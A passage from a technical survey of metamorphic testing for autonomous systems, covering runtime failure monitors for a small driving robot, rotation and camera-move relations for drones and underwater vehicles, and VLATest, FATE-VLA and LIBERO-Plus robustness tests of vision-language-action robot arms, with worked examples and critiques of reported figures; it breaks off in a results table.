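Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded laps with milder disturbances, which the robot completed. These laps are a harder test of false alarms than normal laps. On the first track, mirroring raised an alarm in 53% of the completed laps with badly trained networks and in 50% of those with image filters. The 50% is higher than the 35% for runs in which a filter made the robot leave the track. One likely reason is that a completed lap gives the monitor more time to raise an alarm. Even so, an alarm from the mirroring relation on this track is weak evidence that the robot is about to fail.

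A different threshold would fix part of this. The mirroring scores separated failed from completed runs perfectly for badly trained networks on both tracks. For image filters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.86 on the second track but only 0.40 on the first, which is worse than guessing. A developer would also have to find the right threshold before seeing the failures.

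### Simulation, reaction time and computing cost

The results were less favourable to MarMot in a simulator, where the researchers tested Dave-2, a steering network designed by NVIDIA. The car left the road 65 times because of weather or darkness and 180 times because of bad training.

| Monitor | Weather and darkness | Badly trained networks | False alarms in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirroring | 54% | 43% | 20% |
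| MarMot, contrast | 17% | 88% | 20% |
| SelfOracle, best version | 100% | 79% | 17% |

Ayerdi and colleagues report that MarMot detected up to 54% of the outside disturbances and 88% of the faults in training, but no single relation achieved both rates. SelfOracle would have been the better choice for this car. The best relation was mirroring on the robot but contrast in the simulator, so a developer would need trial runs with known failures before choosing one. Using several relations at once would probably catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

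An alarm also has to come early enough for the car to slow down or hand over to a driver. When the researchers counted only alarms that came at least one or two seconds before the robot left the track, every monitor did much worse on outside disturbances. For badly trained networks, MarMot's results hardly changed even when alarms had to come four seconds ahead.

Each relation requires one extra run of the steering network per frame. The LeoRover has no graphics processor for this work and takes ten pictures per second, so it has a tenth of a second to process each one. Four of the relations met this limit. The noise relation took 0.169 seconds, apparently because of an inefficient implementation. The ensemble was slightly over the limit and MC Dropout took 0.175 seconds, while the fastest version of SelfOracle took 0.011. With a larger steering network, MarMot should become faster relative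 to the ensemble and MC Dropout, which need many more runs, but SelfOracle's running time wouldn't grow.

Ayerdi and colleagues measured this overhead on the moving robot but evaluated the alarms from recordings, so no alarm stopped the robot. They plan to have the monitor trigger a response, for example slowing the robot down, when the disagreement suddenly rises. That would also show how much the false alarms matter, since a robot that brakes on half of the laps it could have finished may be of little use.

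## Drones and underwater vehicles: rotated worlds and new camera positions

Drones have no lanes to follow and few traffic rules, so testers have taken many of their metamorphic relations from geometry. If a whole field is rotated by 90 degrees, with its trees and landing pad, a drone's route across it should rotate by 90 degrees too. *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Lindvall, Porter and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to drone control software in a simulator at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering. It combined the idea with *model-based testing*, in which a program derives test cases from a model of the system's possible states and actions. The simulated drone carried out commands such as "take off" or "fly to location" among different arrangements of obstacles.

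### A rotated flight, worked through

Let w be a simulated world, including the drone's starting point and target, and let F(w) be the path that the drone flies in it. Let T be a change that rotates every point about a vertical axis and then shifts it by a fixed distance. The relation is

F(T(w)) = T(F(w))

so flying in the moved world should give the same path as moving the original one. In practice, a tester allows a distance of up to ε between the two paths at each moment. The axis has to be vertical because gravity does not turn with the world. On a map this is a change relation, since the path should move by a stated amount. Measured from the obstacles, it is an invariance relation.

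In an invented example, with distances in metres, a drone flies from (0, 0) to a pad at (10, 0), passing through (5, 2) to avoid a pillar at (5, 0). Rotating the world by 90 degrees moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the pad is now at (0, 10), the pillar is at (0, 5), and the drone should pass through (−2, 5). If ε is 0.5, a path through (−1.8, 5) satisfies the relation. A path through (2, 5) is 4 metres off and violates it, but this is a false alarm because the drone has only passed the pillar on the other side at the same safe distance. Comparing the drone's distance from the pillar, which is 2 metres in both runs, would avoid this.

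Some avoidance algorithms satisfy the relation by design. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, tested a simulated drone that treats each obstacle as the source of a repulsive field,

U = ½ k (1/d − 1/d₀)²  if d < d₀, and 0 otherwise

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d₀ the range at which avoidance starts and k a constant. Rotating or shifting the world leaves every distance unchanged, so a violation must come from somewhere else, such as the sensor, rounding or a programming mistake.

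Lindvall and colleagues found a fault of this sort in their drone's avoidance algorithm. The algorithm was sensitive to certain numerical values, which made the drone crash under some conditions. A similar fault could arise in a program that computes an obstacle's direction from the ratio y/x, because the calculation fails when the obstacle is exactly north or south of the drone, where x is 0. A tester who always flies the drone east may never see the failure, but rotating the world in small steps will eventually put an obstacle in that position.

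### The sun stayed where it was

Lindvall and colleagues also ran hundreds of tests with different rotations and noticed that the drone had trouble landing in some. They had rotated every object in the world except the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone's vision system could not handle it.

These follow-ups were not valid for the rotation relation, because T has to move everything, including the sun. Turning the world under a fixed sun is equivalent to moving the sun the other way, so the tests checked whether the drone could land in different light. That is also a reasonable requirement, and the drone failed it. The team solved the problem with a vision sensor that was less sensitive to lighting.

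The violation was therefore evidence of a real fault, but not the one the relation describes. If the testers had also rotated the sun, the shadows would have turned with the objects, and the testers might never have found the fault. A tester who sees such a violation can repeat the run with the sun rotated too. If the landing then succeeds, the lighting caused the failure; if it still fails, the error is probably in the calculations. Testers need to do the same check for wind and anything else that a simulator defines by compass direction.

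### Flying the route backwards

Adigun and colleagues used a different symmetry. Two drones flew separate 100-metre routes without obstacles, then flew them in the opposite direction. The test passed if neither drone started an avoidance manoeuvre and each drone's two flights differed by no more than 1 metre in distance and 3 seconds in time.

The relation held in all but one case, in which a drone took several seconds to register that it had arrived and the flight times differed by about 7 seconds. Adigun and colleagues attributed this to an overload, widened the tolerance from 3 to 10 seconds and saw no more violations. At the usual speed of 1 metre per second, 10 seconds is about a tenth of the flight. The wider tolerance would also pass a drone delayed for nine seconds by a fault in its own software, so discarding overloaded runs and keeping the 3-second limit might have been better.

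Another of their relations placed an obstacle on the route and required the drone to make at least one avoidance manoeuvre when flying in each direction. This amounts to two separate checks, because each flight can be checked without the result of the other. A drone that swerves once on each flight and then hits the obstacle would satisfy the relation.

### Three ways to move a camera

Rotating the whole world, including the drone, should not change the drone's view, but moving only the camera changes it, as when a gust of wind or an underwater current suddenly pushes the vehicle aside. There are three common ways to produce the new picture.

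The cheapest is a flat warp of the old picture, such as DeepTest's shifts and rotations, which ignores *parallax*, the difference in how far near and distant objects move. When a camera moves sideways by b, an object at distance Z moves across the picture by

f × b / Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the camera moves 10 centimetres, a pipe 2 metres away moves by 50 pixels and a wall 20 metres away by 5. Nor can a flat shift reveal the part of the wall that the pipe was hiding. A flat warp is geometrically correct if the camera only turns on the spot, or if the scene itself is flat. Even then, a rotated picture has empty corners that the tester must crop or fill in.

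The second way is to move the camera in a simulator, as testers of robot arms often do. This gets the geometry right, but somebody has to build the scene. Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, also consider simulated pictures too unrealistic for testing vision components.

Their tool uses the third way, a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), which is a network fitted to photographs of a single scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it:

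C = ∫ Tr(t) σ(t) c(t) dt

Here c(t) and σ(t) are the colour and density at distance t along the ray, and Tr(t) is the probability that the ray travels that far without hitting anything. Suppose a ray crosses a patch of haze that stops 20% of the light and then a surface that stops 90% of what is left. The haze contributes 20% of the pixel's colour and the surface contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A camera in a new position sends different rays through the same scene, so the parallax is correct wherever the network has learned the scene's shape accurately.

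### From a one-minute video to 20,556 test pictures

Weihl and colleagues built ten scenes. For five, they steered an underwater drone along walls covered in marine growth, recording about a minute of video each time. The other five show a plane, a bulldozer, a car, a truck and a bicycle. People filmed these with handheld cameras, circling the vehicle as an inspection drone might.

A program called COLMAP selected at least 300 pictures per scene and estimated where the camera had been for each. Weihl and colleagues fitted a network to 90% of the pictures and kept the rest to check its quality, which took between 1.3 and 1.9 hours per scene. They then rendered each view again from its original position and from six new ones:

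- a small sideways move with a small turn, and a large version of both;
- a small vertical move with a small tilt, and a large version of both;
- each of the two small moves with a slight roll added.

The turns and tilts keep the object in view. For example, a camera that moves up also tilts down. Weihl and colleagues chose the moves by hand for each scene because every NeRF has its own scale. A "small" move may be a different distance in each scene, so comparing violation counts between scenes is risky. The six moves produced 20,556 test pictures. The tool renders 2.4 pictures per second at the size used in the tests, while simple edits run at about 300 per second.

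### Relations for position tracking and obstacle detection

The tool counts a violation when a component's outputs on the two rendered pictures, one from the old position and one from the new, differ by more than ε. Weihl and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. For a score on which 1 means perfect agreement, the condition for a violation is

1 − score > ε

The underwater vehicle tests covered four *interest point detectors*, which pick out distinctive spots in a picture. Navigation software follows these spots from frame to frame to work out how the vehicle has moved. SIFT and ORB use fixed formulas, while SuperPoint and UnSuperPoint are trained networks. Each detector returned its 100 highest-confidence points. The main score is *repeatability*, the share of points that reappear within 2 pixels of where they should be after the camera moves. If 85 of the 100 points reappear,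 the score is 0.85, which violates the relation at a tolerance of 0.1 and satisfies it at 0.2. A second score compares the areas of the picture that the points cover.

The tool calculates where a point should reappear using a *homography*, which is itself a flat warp. This is exact for a flat wall but not for marine growth that sticks out from it. With the camera from the earlier example, a wall 1 metre away shifts by 100 pixels in the image, while a tuft protruding 5 centimetres from it shifts by 105. A detector that correctly finds the tuft again would be about 5 pixels from the predicted position, which exceeds the 2-pixel limit, so some of the violations may be false alarms.

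The drone tests used image classifiers in place of obstacle detectors. MobileNet and EfficientNetB0 are small enough to run on a drone, with 4 to 5 million weights each, while Xception has 23 million and VGG16 has 138 million. Each classifier returns scores for 1,000 classes, and these scores should hardly change when the camera moves. The classifiers identify what a picture shows but not where it is, so the test does not establish whether a drone would avoid the object.

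One way to compare two lists of scores is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. A change in similarity doesn't always match a change in the object the classifier names. Suppose the only classes are truck and bus. If their scores go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.89, which is a violation at the tightest tolerance, even though the top class is still truck. If they go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the similarity is 0.999 and the relation holds, even though the top class is now bus. Weihl and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the top class stayed the same.

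### Rendering errors and the verdicts

Moving the camera further from its original path generally caused more violations, both in the classifiers' cosine similarity and in the area covered by interest points. Weihl and colleagues compared these moves with three edits from DeepXplore: a brightness change, a large patch of noise and several small black patches. On average, the new viewpoints disturbed the area covered by interest points more than the edits did.

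However, a NeRF renders less accurately as the camera moves away from where the original photographs were taken. Where few photographs cover a view, blurred or noisy patches appear, which Weihl and colleagues call "ghost walls". Reflective surfaces also cause errors. The extra violations may therefore come from the harder viewpoint, the less accurate image, or both.

To measure the effect of rendering alone, Weihl and colleagues compared real photographs with renderings from the same positions. An ideal NeRF would cause no difference, but every component's output changed to some extent. MobileNet had the lowest scores of the four classifiers in 13 of 15 comparisons, and ORB's points were the most repeatable. Replacing a photograph with a rendering generally changed the classifiers' output more than moving the camera did, as measured by the distance between the two lists of scores.

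Components also tended to agree better where the rendering was closer to the photograph. The correlation between repeatability and a standard measure of image similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. The paper's table lists 36 of 48 such correlations as statistically significant, though its text gives 38.

Because the relation compares two rendered pictures, it removes the part of this effect that both share. AutoMT lacked this advantage because it compared a real recording with a generated clip. Errors that appear only in the new view remain, and the comparison with photographs probably underestimates them because it used the positions where a NeRF is most accurate. Similarity scores are little help at the new positions because there are no photographs from there. A tester can only compare the new view with the old one, and the two would differ even if the rendering were perfect.

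In one of the paper's examples, MobileNet assigned the label "trash can" with 53% confidence to an image simulating a large vertical camera move. That is a good reason to inspect the image, but confirming the fault would require a real photograph from the same position.

Weihl and colleagues suggest a quick check for ghost walls that flags any picture in which an interest point detector finds fewer than 100 points. Discarding every flagged picture might also discard real failures of the detector under test, so the check should use a different detector.

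### Relations that apply only in some situations

The landing tests went wrong because the light had changed, and AutoMT's speed-limit relation went wrong because the car might already be driving slowly enough. One remedy is to state when a relation applies. *Towards a Metamorphic Testing Architecture for Software-Defined Drone Systems* (Fredericks, Jacobs and DeVries, 2024) takes this approach with a tool called DroneMR. According to Yousefizadeh and colleagues, DroneMR uses evolutionary search to generate varied and uncertain operating conditions for a simulated micro-drone, and infers relations that depend on the context. It is meant for use before release and during flight.

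Two of the same researchers explain such relations in more detail. DeVries and Fredericks, in *Triggering Adaptation via Contextual Metamorphic Relations*, write them as

C ⇒ MR

where C is the context and MR the metamorphic relation. A violation counts only if C is true. Their example is a toy drone that shines infrared light downwards. If its sensor picks up a reflection, the drone increases thrust and climbs; otherwise it descends. The idea came from a cheap toy drone that one researcher's child used and that would simply fly away outdoors.

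If the last reading was above zero, the drone should be climbing, so the reflection should weaken or at least grow more slowly. Readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 satisfy this relation because the increase falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 violate it, and the drone then starts descending. The paper's formula joins the two conditions with "and", which would make any increase a violation. A steady stray reading, perhaps from sunlight, would satisfy the relation while the drone kept climbing.

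If the last reading was zero, the drone should be descending, and the next reading should be zero or higher. A light sensor can't return less than zero, so this formula is always true. The relation is useful only with the time limit that DeVries and Fredericks add in words, which requires a reflection to appear within the longest time a descent should take. If none appears by then, the drone increases thrust to slow its fall.

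These relations compare successive moments of one flight, so they need no second run. However, the monitor cannot control its inputs, so it can check a relation only when a suitable situation occurs. DeVries and Fredericks also define the relations and the responses by hand, with no guarantee that they cover every situation.

*A Metamorphic Artificial Age Score Decision-Support Prototype for Flight-Log-Based Drone Propeller Health* (2026) tests a maintenance score rather than the drone's flying. It applies six metamorphic relations to formulas that estimate propeller wear from flight logs, where nobody knows the correct score. For example, a larger tracking error should raise the score, but a battery problem alone should not make it critical.

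## Robot arms under changed cameras and unfamiliar objects: VLATest, 2025

Developers of vision-language-action models usually test them on a small set of hand-arranged scenes. In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead generated thousands of random scenes in ManiSkill2, a simulator for robot arms. They then took the scenes in which a model had succeeded, changed the lighting or moved the camera, and checked whether it succeeded again.

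### How VLATest builds a scene

Ten settings, which the paper calls operators, define a scene. Three are the type, position and orientation of the *target objects*, the ones that the instruction names. Four are the number, type, position and orientation of the *distractors*, other objects that the robot should leave alone. The last three are the intensity of the light and the position and orientation of the camera. VLATest sets them as follows:

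1. Draw the target objects at random. If the task is impossible with them, draw again.
2. Give each target a random position and orientation, at least 15 centimetres from any other object.
3. Draw the chosen number of distractors from the remaining objects and place them in the same way.
4. To vary the light, multiply its normal intensity by a random factor α between 1/20 and 20.
5. To vary the camera, move it by a random distance d of up to 5 centimetres and turn it by a random angle θ of up to 5 degrees around each axis.

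VLATest checks for impossible tasks using a list that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand. For example, an apple can go on a plate, but not on a ball or in a Coke can. The list covers only combinations of objects, so it doesn't guarantee that a capable robot could complete the task in a particular scene. Wang and colleagues suggest having a conventional controller solve the scenes to produce training data, which would also confirm that the tasks are possible. They inspected the most extreme light and camera settings and found that people could still recognise the images and that the whole scene stayed in view.

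### A relation on the outcome

Let S(x) be 1 if the robot passes the success check in scene x, and 0 if it fails. For a copy x′ with different light or a moved camera, the metamorphic relation is

if S(x) = 1, then S(x′) = 1

Wang and colleagues describe VLATest as a fuzzer and mention metamorphic methods only as future work, but these two experiments have the form of metamorphic tests. The relation compares only outcomes, so, like the success check, it misses detours and collisions. Later work compares the movements themselves.

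The success check already shows whether each run succeeded, but comparing runs helps to find the cause of a failure. A robot can fail in a random scene for many reasons, but if it fails only after the camera has moved, the camera change is the likely cause.

### Seven models and 1,434 successes

Wang and colleagues tested seven models: three training stages of Google's RT-1 (released in December 2022), RT-1-X (October 2023), two sizes of Octo (December 2023) and OpenVLA (June 2024). OpenVLA has 7.6 billion weights and the others have at most 93 million. All seven are now old, and researchers have since tested newer models under similar changes, for example in the benchmark LIBERO-Plus.

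VLATest tested each model on four tasks, using 1,000 random scenes per task with up to three distractors and the normal light and camera. The models succeeded in 12.8% of attempts to pick up an object, 6.0% of attempts to move one object near another, 1.2% of attempts to put one object on another, and 0.5% of attempts to put one object into another. The best result was 34.4%, by the most fully trained RT-1 at picking up objects.

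Of these 28,000 runs, 1,434 succeeded. Wang and colleagues repeated each successful run three times with random changes to the lighting and three times with random changes to the camera. The paper's total of 18,604 scenes includes the 8,604 altered scenes this produced.

| Task | Passed with normal settings | Still passed in changed light | Still passed with a moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 895 | 45% | 41% |
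| Move near | 423 | 95% | 27% |
| Put on | 79 | 69% | 8% |
| Put into | 37 | 45% | 4% |
| All | 1,434 | 61.3% | 34.0% |

The totals combine tasks with very different results. Changing the light hardly affected "move near" but eliminated more than half of the successes in "pick up". Extra light did more harm than dimming. The models repeated only about 40% of their successes at over 8 times the normal intensity, compared with about 60% at 0.15 times.

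When the camera was moved, the most fully trained version of RT-1 repeated 45.6% of its successes and OpenVLA repeated 31.3%, but both versions of Octo repeated less than 10%. OpenVLA did best under changed lighting, repeating 179 of 217 successes, or 82%. (The paper prints 169, but its figures for the four tasks add up to 179.) Wang and colleagues suggest that Octo did worse because it had about half as many training demonstrations as the others, and that OpenVLA did better because its image encoders were trained on a wide range of pictures. Both explanations are plausible, but the models differ in so many ways that the experiment can't confirm either.

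### Would the same scenes have passed twice?

Rerunning only successful scenes can exaggerate the harm a change does, because some of the successes were luck. Suppose a model passes each of 100 easy scenes nine times out of ten and each of 900 hard scenes one time in ten. On the first run, it passes about 90 easy scenes and 90 hard ones. If the tester reruns those 180 scenes without changing anything, the model passes about 81 of the easy ones and 9 of the hard ones, which is half as many successes as before.

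Wang and colleagues did not rerun the successful scenes unchanged. They ran each scene once per model and argue that this has little effect on their findings because they wanted to measure overall performance rather than success in any one scene. That is a good argument for an average over 1,000 random scenes, but not for a subset of scenes selected because the model passed them.

Results can vary widely between runs in some models. GR00T N1.7, a newer model, turns random noise into movements, so the same scene can pass on one run and fail on the next, as Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in an earlier version, GR00T-N1.5, in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They repeated an experiment ten times, with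 ten attempts at each scene, and one trained copy's success rate ranged from 12% to 28%.

VLATest's own results suggest that luck played a much smaller part for most of its models. Two RT-1 versions and OpenVLA together passed 250 "move near" scenes, then passed all 750 repeats in changed light. If many of the original successes had been lucky, some repeats would have failed. This fits how the models work, since they normally choose the most probable action rather than a random one. A perfect score is still surprising when the light can be 20 times brighter, so it is worth checking whether the change reached the images in this task. If it did not, the runs were in effect unchanged repeats, which would still indicate that luck mattered little.

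Octo starts from random noise, so its losses are harder to interpret, but it contributed only 82 of the 1,434 successes. The losses in "pick up" are also somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues report an effect even when they dimmed the light by less than 10%, which could reflect extreme sensitivity or ordinary variation between runs. Both experiments started from the same successes, so luck cannot explain why moving the camera did more harm overall than changing the light.

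Another limitation is that the design can only detect losses. VLATest did not rerun the 26,566 failed attempts with a moved camera, and some of them might have succeeded. The 34.0% is therefore the share of successful attempts that still succeeded after the camera moved, although the paper describes it as the new success rate as a share of the old one. If just 3.6% of the failed attempts had succeeded, the overall success rate would have stayed the same, though that seems unlikely for models this sensitive.

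A better design runs every scene both ways and counts the changes in both directions. Yang and colleagues do this with *McNemar's test* when they compare two models. If b scenes go from success to failure and c go from failure to success, the test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 60 losses and 40 gains, the result is 3.61. A tester who reran only the successful scenes would see the 60 losses and probably blame the change, but the full data would not be enough to rule out chance.

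The two runs also have to use the same scene. Testers often rely on a *seed*, a number that fixes a program's random choices, but *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that identical seeds do not guarantee identical scenes in several robot benchmarks. In one, RoboTwin, the positions of the clutter can depend on how many runs the program has already done. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports rerunning a published model with its official seeds and getting scores that differed by more than 27% on three tasks. VLATest describes each scene by the positions of its objects, so this problem should affect it less.

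### A fault, or a demand the model was never built to meet?

A failure under a moved camera can reasonably be called a fault, because the target object has not moved, the instruction is the same, and the original movement would still work. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) sets out the conditions for this argument. The model must output movements relative to the robot's base, both views must show what the task requires, and the change must not alter the task's meaning. If the model outputs movements relative to the camera instead, its commands should change when the camera moves, but the outcome should stay the same.

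The camera change is also realistic. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), small shifts between camera and robot are unavoidable in homes and offices. To be useful there, a robot has to keep working after someone bumps its camera.

OpenVLA's developers state in its model card that the model does not generalise to setups missing from its training data, and they advise users to record demonstrations on their own setup and train it further. By that standard, a failure after the camera has moved is a documented limitation.

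At a distance of 1 metre, rotating the camera by five degrees shifts the apparent position of a drinks can by almost 9 centimetres, which is more than the can's width. A model that has learned to link places in the picture to places on the table will close its gripper beside the can. Engineers expect the same error from a conventional robot, so they recalibrate it whenever its camera moves. However, the arm shifts in the picture along with the can, so a model could in principle use their relative positions to correct itself.

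Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, found that models often don't learn to do this. They trained three kinds of model on images from many camera positions. The models often inferred the camera's position from the fixed table and floor, and one model, examined more closely, did worse when the researchers varied the positions of the robot and the table. Giving the models the camera's position and direction improved the average success rate in all 18 combinations of model and task. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, went from 19.6% to 54.4% success at lifting a block. The models in VLATest had no such information, so their failures are partly excusable, but the result also suggests that developers could have avoided some of them.

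Whether a violation is a fault therefore depends on what the robot is for. In a factory cell with a bolted-down camera, the relation is stricter than the job requires, and the result mainly shows how carefully the installer must position the camera. For a robot sold for kitchens, a camera shift of 5 centimetres and 5 degrees is a reasonable test, and a failure is a fault in the product even if the model's developers warned about it. The manufacturer could fix it without retraining the model, as *AnyCamVLA* does by converting each new picture into the view from the original camera position.

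### Distractors, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions

Wang and colleagues generated 100 new scenes per task for each number of distractors from zero to four. In "pick up", the average success rate fell from 17.3% with no distractors to 8.3% with four. In "move near", it fell from 8.3% to either 1.1% or 2.3%, as the paper gives both figures. In the other two tasks, the success rate was close to zero even without distractors.

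The models had particular trouble grasping the right object. In the "pick up" task, they grasped it in 199 of 700 runs without distractors and in 107 of 700 with four. In one case, RT-1-X picked up a Pepsi can when it stood alone but took a 7 Up can instead when a 7 Up can and a Red Bull can were also on the table. Despite such mix-ups, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of similar and dissimilar distractors.

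To test unfamiliar objects, Wang and colleagues generated another 1,000 scenes per task from a collection of 56 objects called YCB, which they say was not in the models' training data. Average success fell from 12.8% to 3.3% in "pick up" and from 6.0% to 2.0% in "move near". Most of the additional failures came at the first step, grasping the right object, and the researchers conclude that the models often did not recognise it. But a model may also recognise an object and fail to grip it because of its shape. Testing the same shapes with familiar and unfamiliar surfaces would help separate the two explanations.

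Both experiments compare averages over separate sets of scenes, so neither is strictly a metamorphic test. A metamorphic version would take a scene in which the robot has already succeeded and either add distractors or replace the target with an unfamiliar object of similar size and shape.

The experiment on instructions did use matched scenes. The language model GPT-4o wrote ten rewordings of each instruction, and two of the researchers checked that the meaning stayed the same. The models being tested then attempted all the original scenes again, each with a randomly chosen rewording. These included scenes they had failed before, so the averages reflect gains as well as losses.

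Average success in "pick up" fell by about a third, from 12.8% to 8.6%. The paper reports a fall of 1.7% in "move near", but its figures for the individual models imply about 15%. OpenVLA, which contains the language model Llama 2, was the most robust and improved slightly in "pick up", from 5.9% to 6.4%. When the instruction was to "place" one object near another instead of "move" it, OpenVLA succeeded in 17.6% of scenes, while no other model succeeded in more than 5%.

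### Steering towards failures: FATE-VLA

The models tested in VLATest failed in nearly every random scene. Newer models succeed more often, so random testing wastes more runs on scenes they can handle. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the results of earlier runs to predict which new scenes will make a model fail. It varies only the type, position and orientation of the target object, not the camera or lighting. In the experiments, the robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple, a spoon or a sponge.

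FATE-VLA builds on *adaptive random testing*, which generates several random candidates and runs the one least like any earlier scene. After at least one success and one failure, FATE-VLA also trains a small model to predict failures from the three settings, and retrains it after every run. The model is either a decision tree or a *random forest*, which combines many trees.

Kanwal and colleagues tried two ways of using the predictions. The simpler one sorts the candidates from the least to the most familiar and runs the first that the predictor expects to fail. The other generates some of its candidates near earlier failures and gives each candidate the score

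score = α × p + (1 − α) × d

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the distance from the nearest earlier scene, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight α (unrelated to VLATest's light factor) is i/N for the i-th of N tests, up to a maximum of 0.85.

Suppose N is 200 and the tool has two candidate scenes, a risky but familiar one (p = 0.9, d = 0.2) and a safer but unusual one (p = 0.3, d = 0.8). At test 50, α is 0.25 and the scenes score 0.375 and 0.675, so the tool runs the unusual one. At test 150, α is 0.75 and they score 0.725 and 0.425, so it runs the risky one. The search therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

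The table shows the median share of scenes that failed across ten repetitions of about 200 tests each. The last column gives the best of four guided variants.

| Model | Random scenes | Adaptive random testing | Best guided variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

For the first three models, even the weakest guided variant found at least 11 percentage points more failures than random testing. Variety alone added at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions. OpenVLA failed almost every test, so guidance could add little.

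Kanwal and colleagues describe a drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the tool chose harder scenes, not because the model got worse. The 64.4% is the better estimate of how often the model succeeds in scenes of this kind, and the 34.7% measures how well the tool finds failures.

A tool that learns where a model fails might keep finding the same failure. Kanwal and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much of the table the failed scenes covered. For GR00T-N1.6, coverage rose from 78.2% with random scenes to 83.0% with the best guided variant. But the variant that found the most failures in this model found them with only 84.8% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random testing. With the weighted score, the tool found failures with 97.1% of the objects and only slightly fewer failures in total.

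*VLAMotor* (2026), another guided generator, favours scenes far from the model's training data and reports failures in 92.33% of 1,200 tests. That figure means little on its own, because OpenVLA failed 90.25% of *VLAMotor*'s tests but had already failed about 95% of VLATest's random scenes. In a more useful direct comparison, with equal numbers of tests on OpenVLA and RT-1, *VLAMotor* found a higher share of failures than VLATest.

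Failures from a guided search also need repeating, since a model like GR00T may pass the same scene on the next attempt. Failed scenes cannot serve as source tests for VLATest's relation, which applies only to scenes the robot has passed. Successes near a cluster of failures may be more useful as source tests, because a small change to the light or the camera might make the robot fail.

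## When an unchanged result is the fault: LIBERO-Plus, 2025

OpenVLA coped best with reworded instructions in VLATest, but this may not be a strength. A robot may keep succeeding after a rewording because it understands the new words or because it never used the original instruction. An invariance relation holds in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a change relation.

### Correct answers that rest on the background

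Researchers in image recognition had already met this problem. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, mention a classifier that labelled any picture with a bright background "wolf", whatever else was in it. (This Tian is not DeepTest's.) They looked for such cases with a pair of relations:

D(M(i), M(iₚ)) ≤ Δₚ

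D(M(i), M(iᵣ)) ≥ Δᵣ

M(i) is the network's output for picture i, and D is the difference between two outputs. In the invariance relation, the copy iₚ keeps the object and changes the background, so the output should change by at most Δₚ. In the change relation, the copy iᵣ keeps the background and removes the object, so the output should change by at least Δᵣ.

Tian and colleagues altered each picture in up to 38 ways. Some pasted the object onto a new background, and others painted over the object with a plain colour. Instead of fixing the two limits, they gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the correct label has probability p and rank j on the original picture, and p′ and j′ on the altered one. The two parts of the score are

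- background changed: (1 − max(0, p − p′)/p) × (1 − max(0, 1/j − 1/j′))
- object removed: (max(0, p − p′)/p) × max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)

and the overall score is their average. In an invented example, a classifier ranks "computer mouse" first with a probability of 0.8. On a new background the probability is 0.6 and the label still ranks first, which gives 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. With the mouse painted over, the probability is again 0.6 and the label again ranks first, which gives 0.25 × 0 = 0. The overall score is 0.375. The first relation alone would have made this answer look fairly sound.

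The researchers tested ten image classifiers and ten object detectors. Depending on the model, 5.3% to 6.7% of the classifiers' correct answers were confident but scored 0.5 or less. For the detectors, 8.5% to 29.1% of correctly located objects scored that low. The paper's headline figures, 5.3% and 8.5%, are therefore the lowest in each group.

Five students then judged 100 low-scoring answers from one classifier, using a tool that highlights the parts of a picture behind an answer. More than three students objected to 54% of the answers with scores below 0.1, but to only 6% of those between 0.4 and 0.5. The published rates include all answers with scores up to 0.5, so they probably count many that people would accept. Painting over an object can also leave its outline, and a mouse-shaped patch beside a keyboard still suggests a mouse.

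The score seems to measure something real, though. When Tian and colleagues pasted objects from low-scoring pictures into low-scoring backgrounds, they fooled a classifier in 66.2% of attempts, compared with 36.0% when they chose the pictures at random.

### Seven changes to a robot's task

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks for a robot arm, divided into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025 several vision-language-action models succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and changed one of seven things at a time:

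- the position, distance or direction of the camera that overlooks the table;
- the arm's starting pose;
- the wording of the instruction;
- the light;
- the textures of the table and the room;
- the sharpness of the images, for example with blur or fog;
- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target.

LIBERO-Plus compared average success rates with and without each change, so it applied VLATest's relation on outcomes to averages instead of matched pairs. The table shows four of the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, and the second row shows a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the robot's wrist camera.

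| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Textures | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
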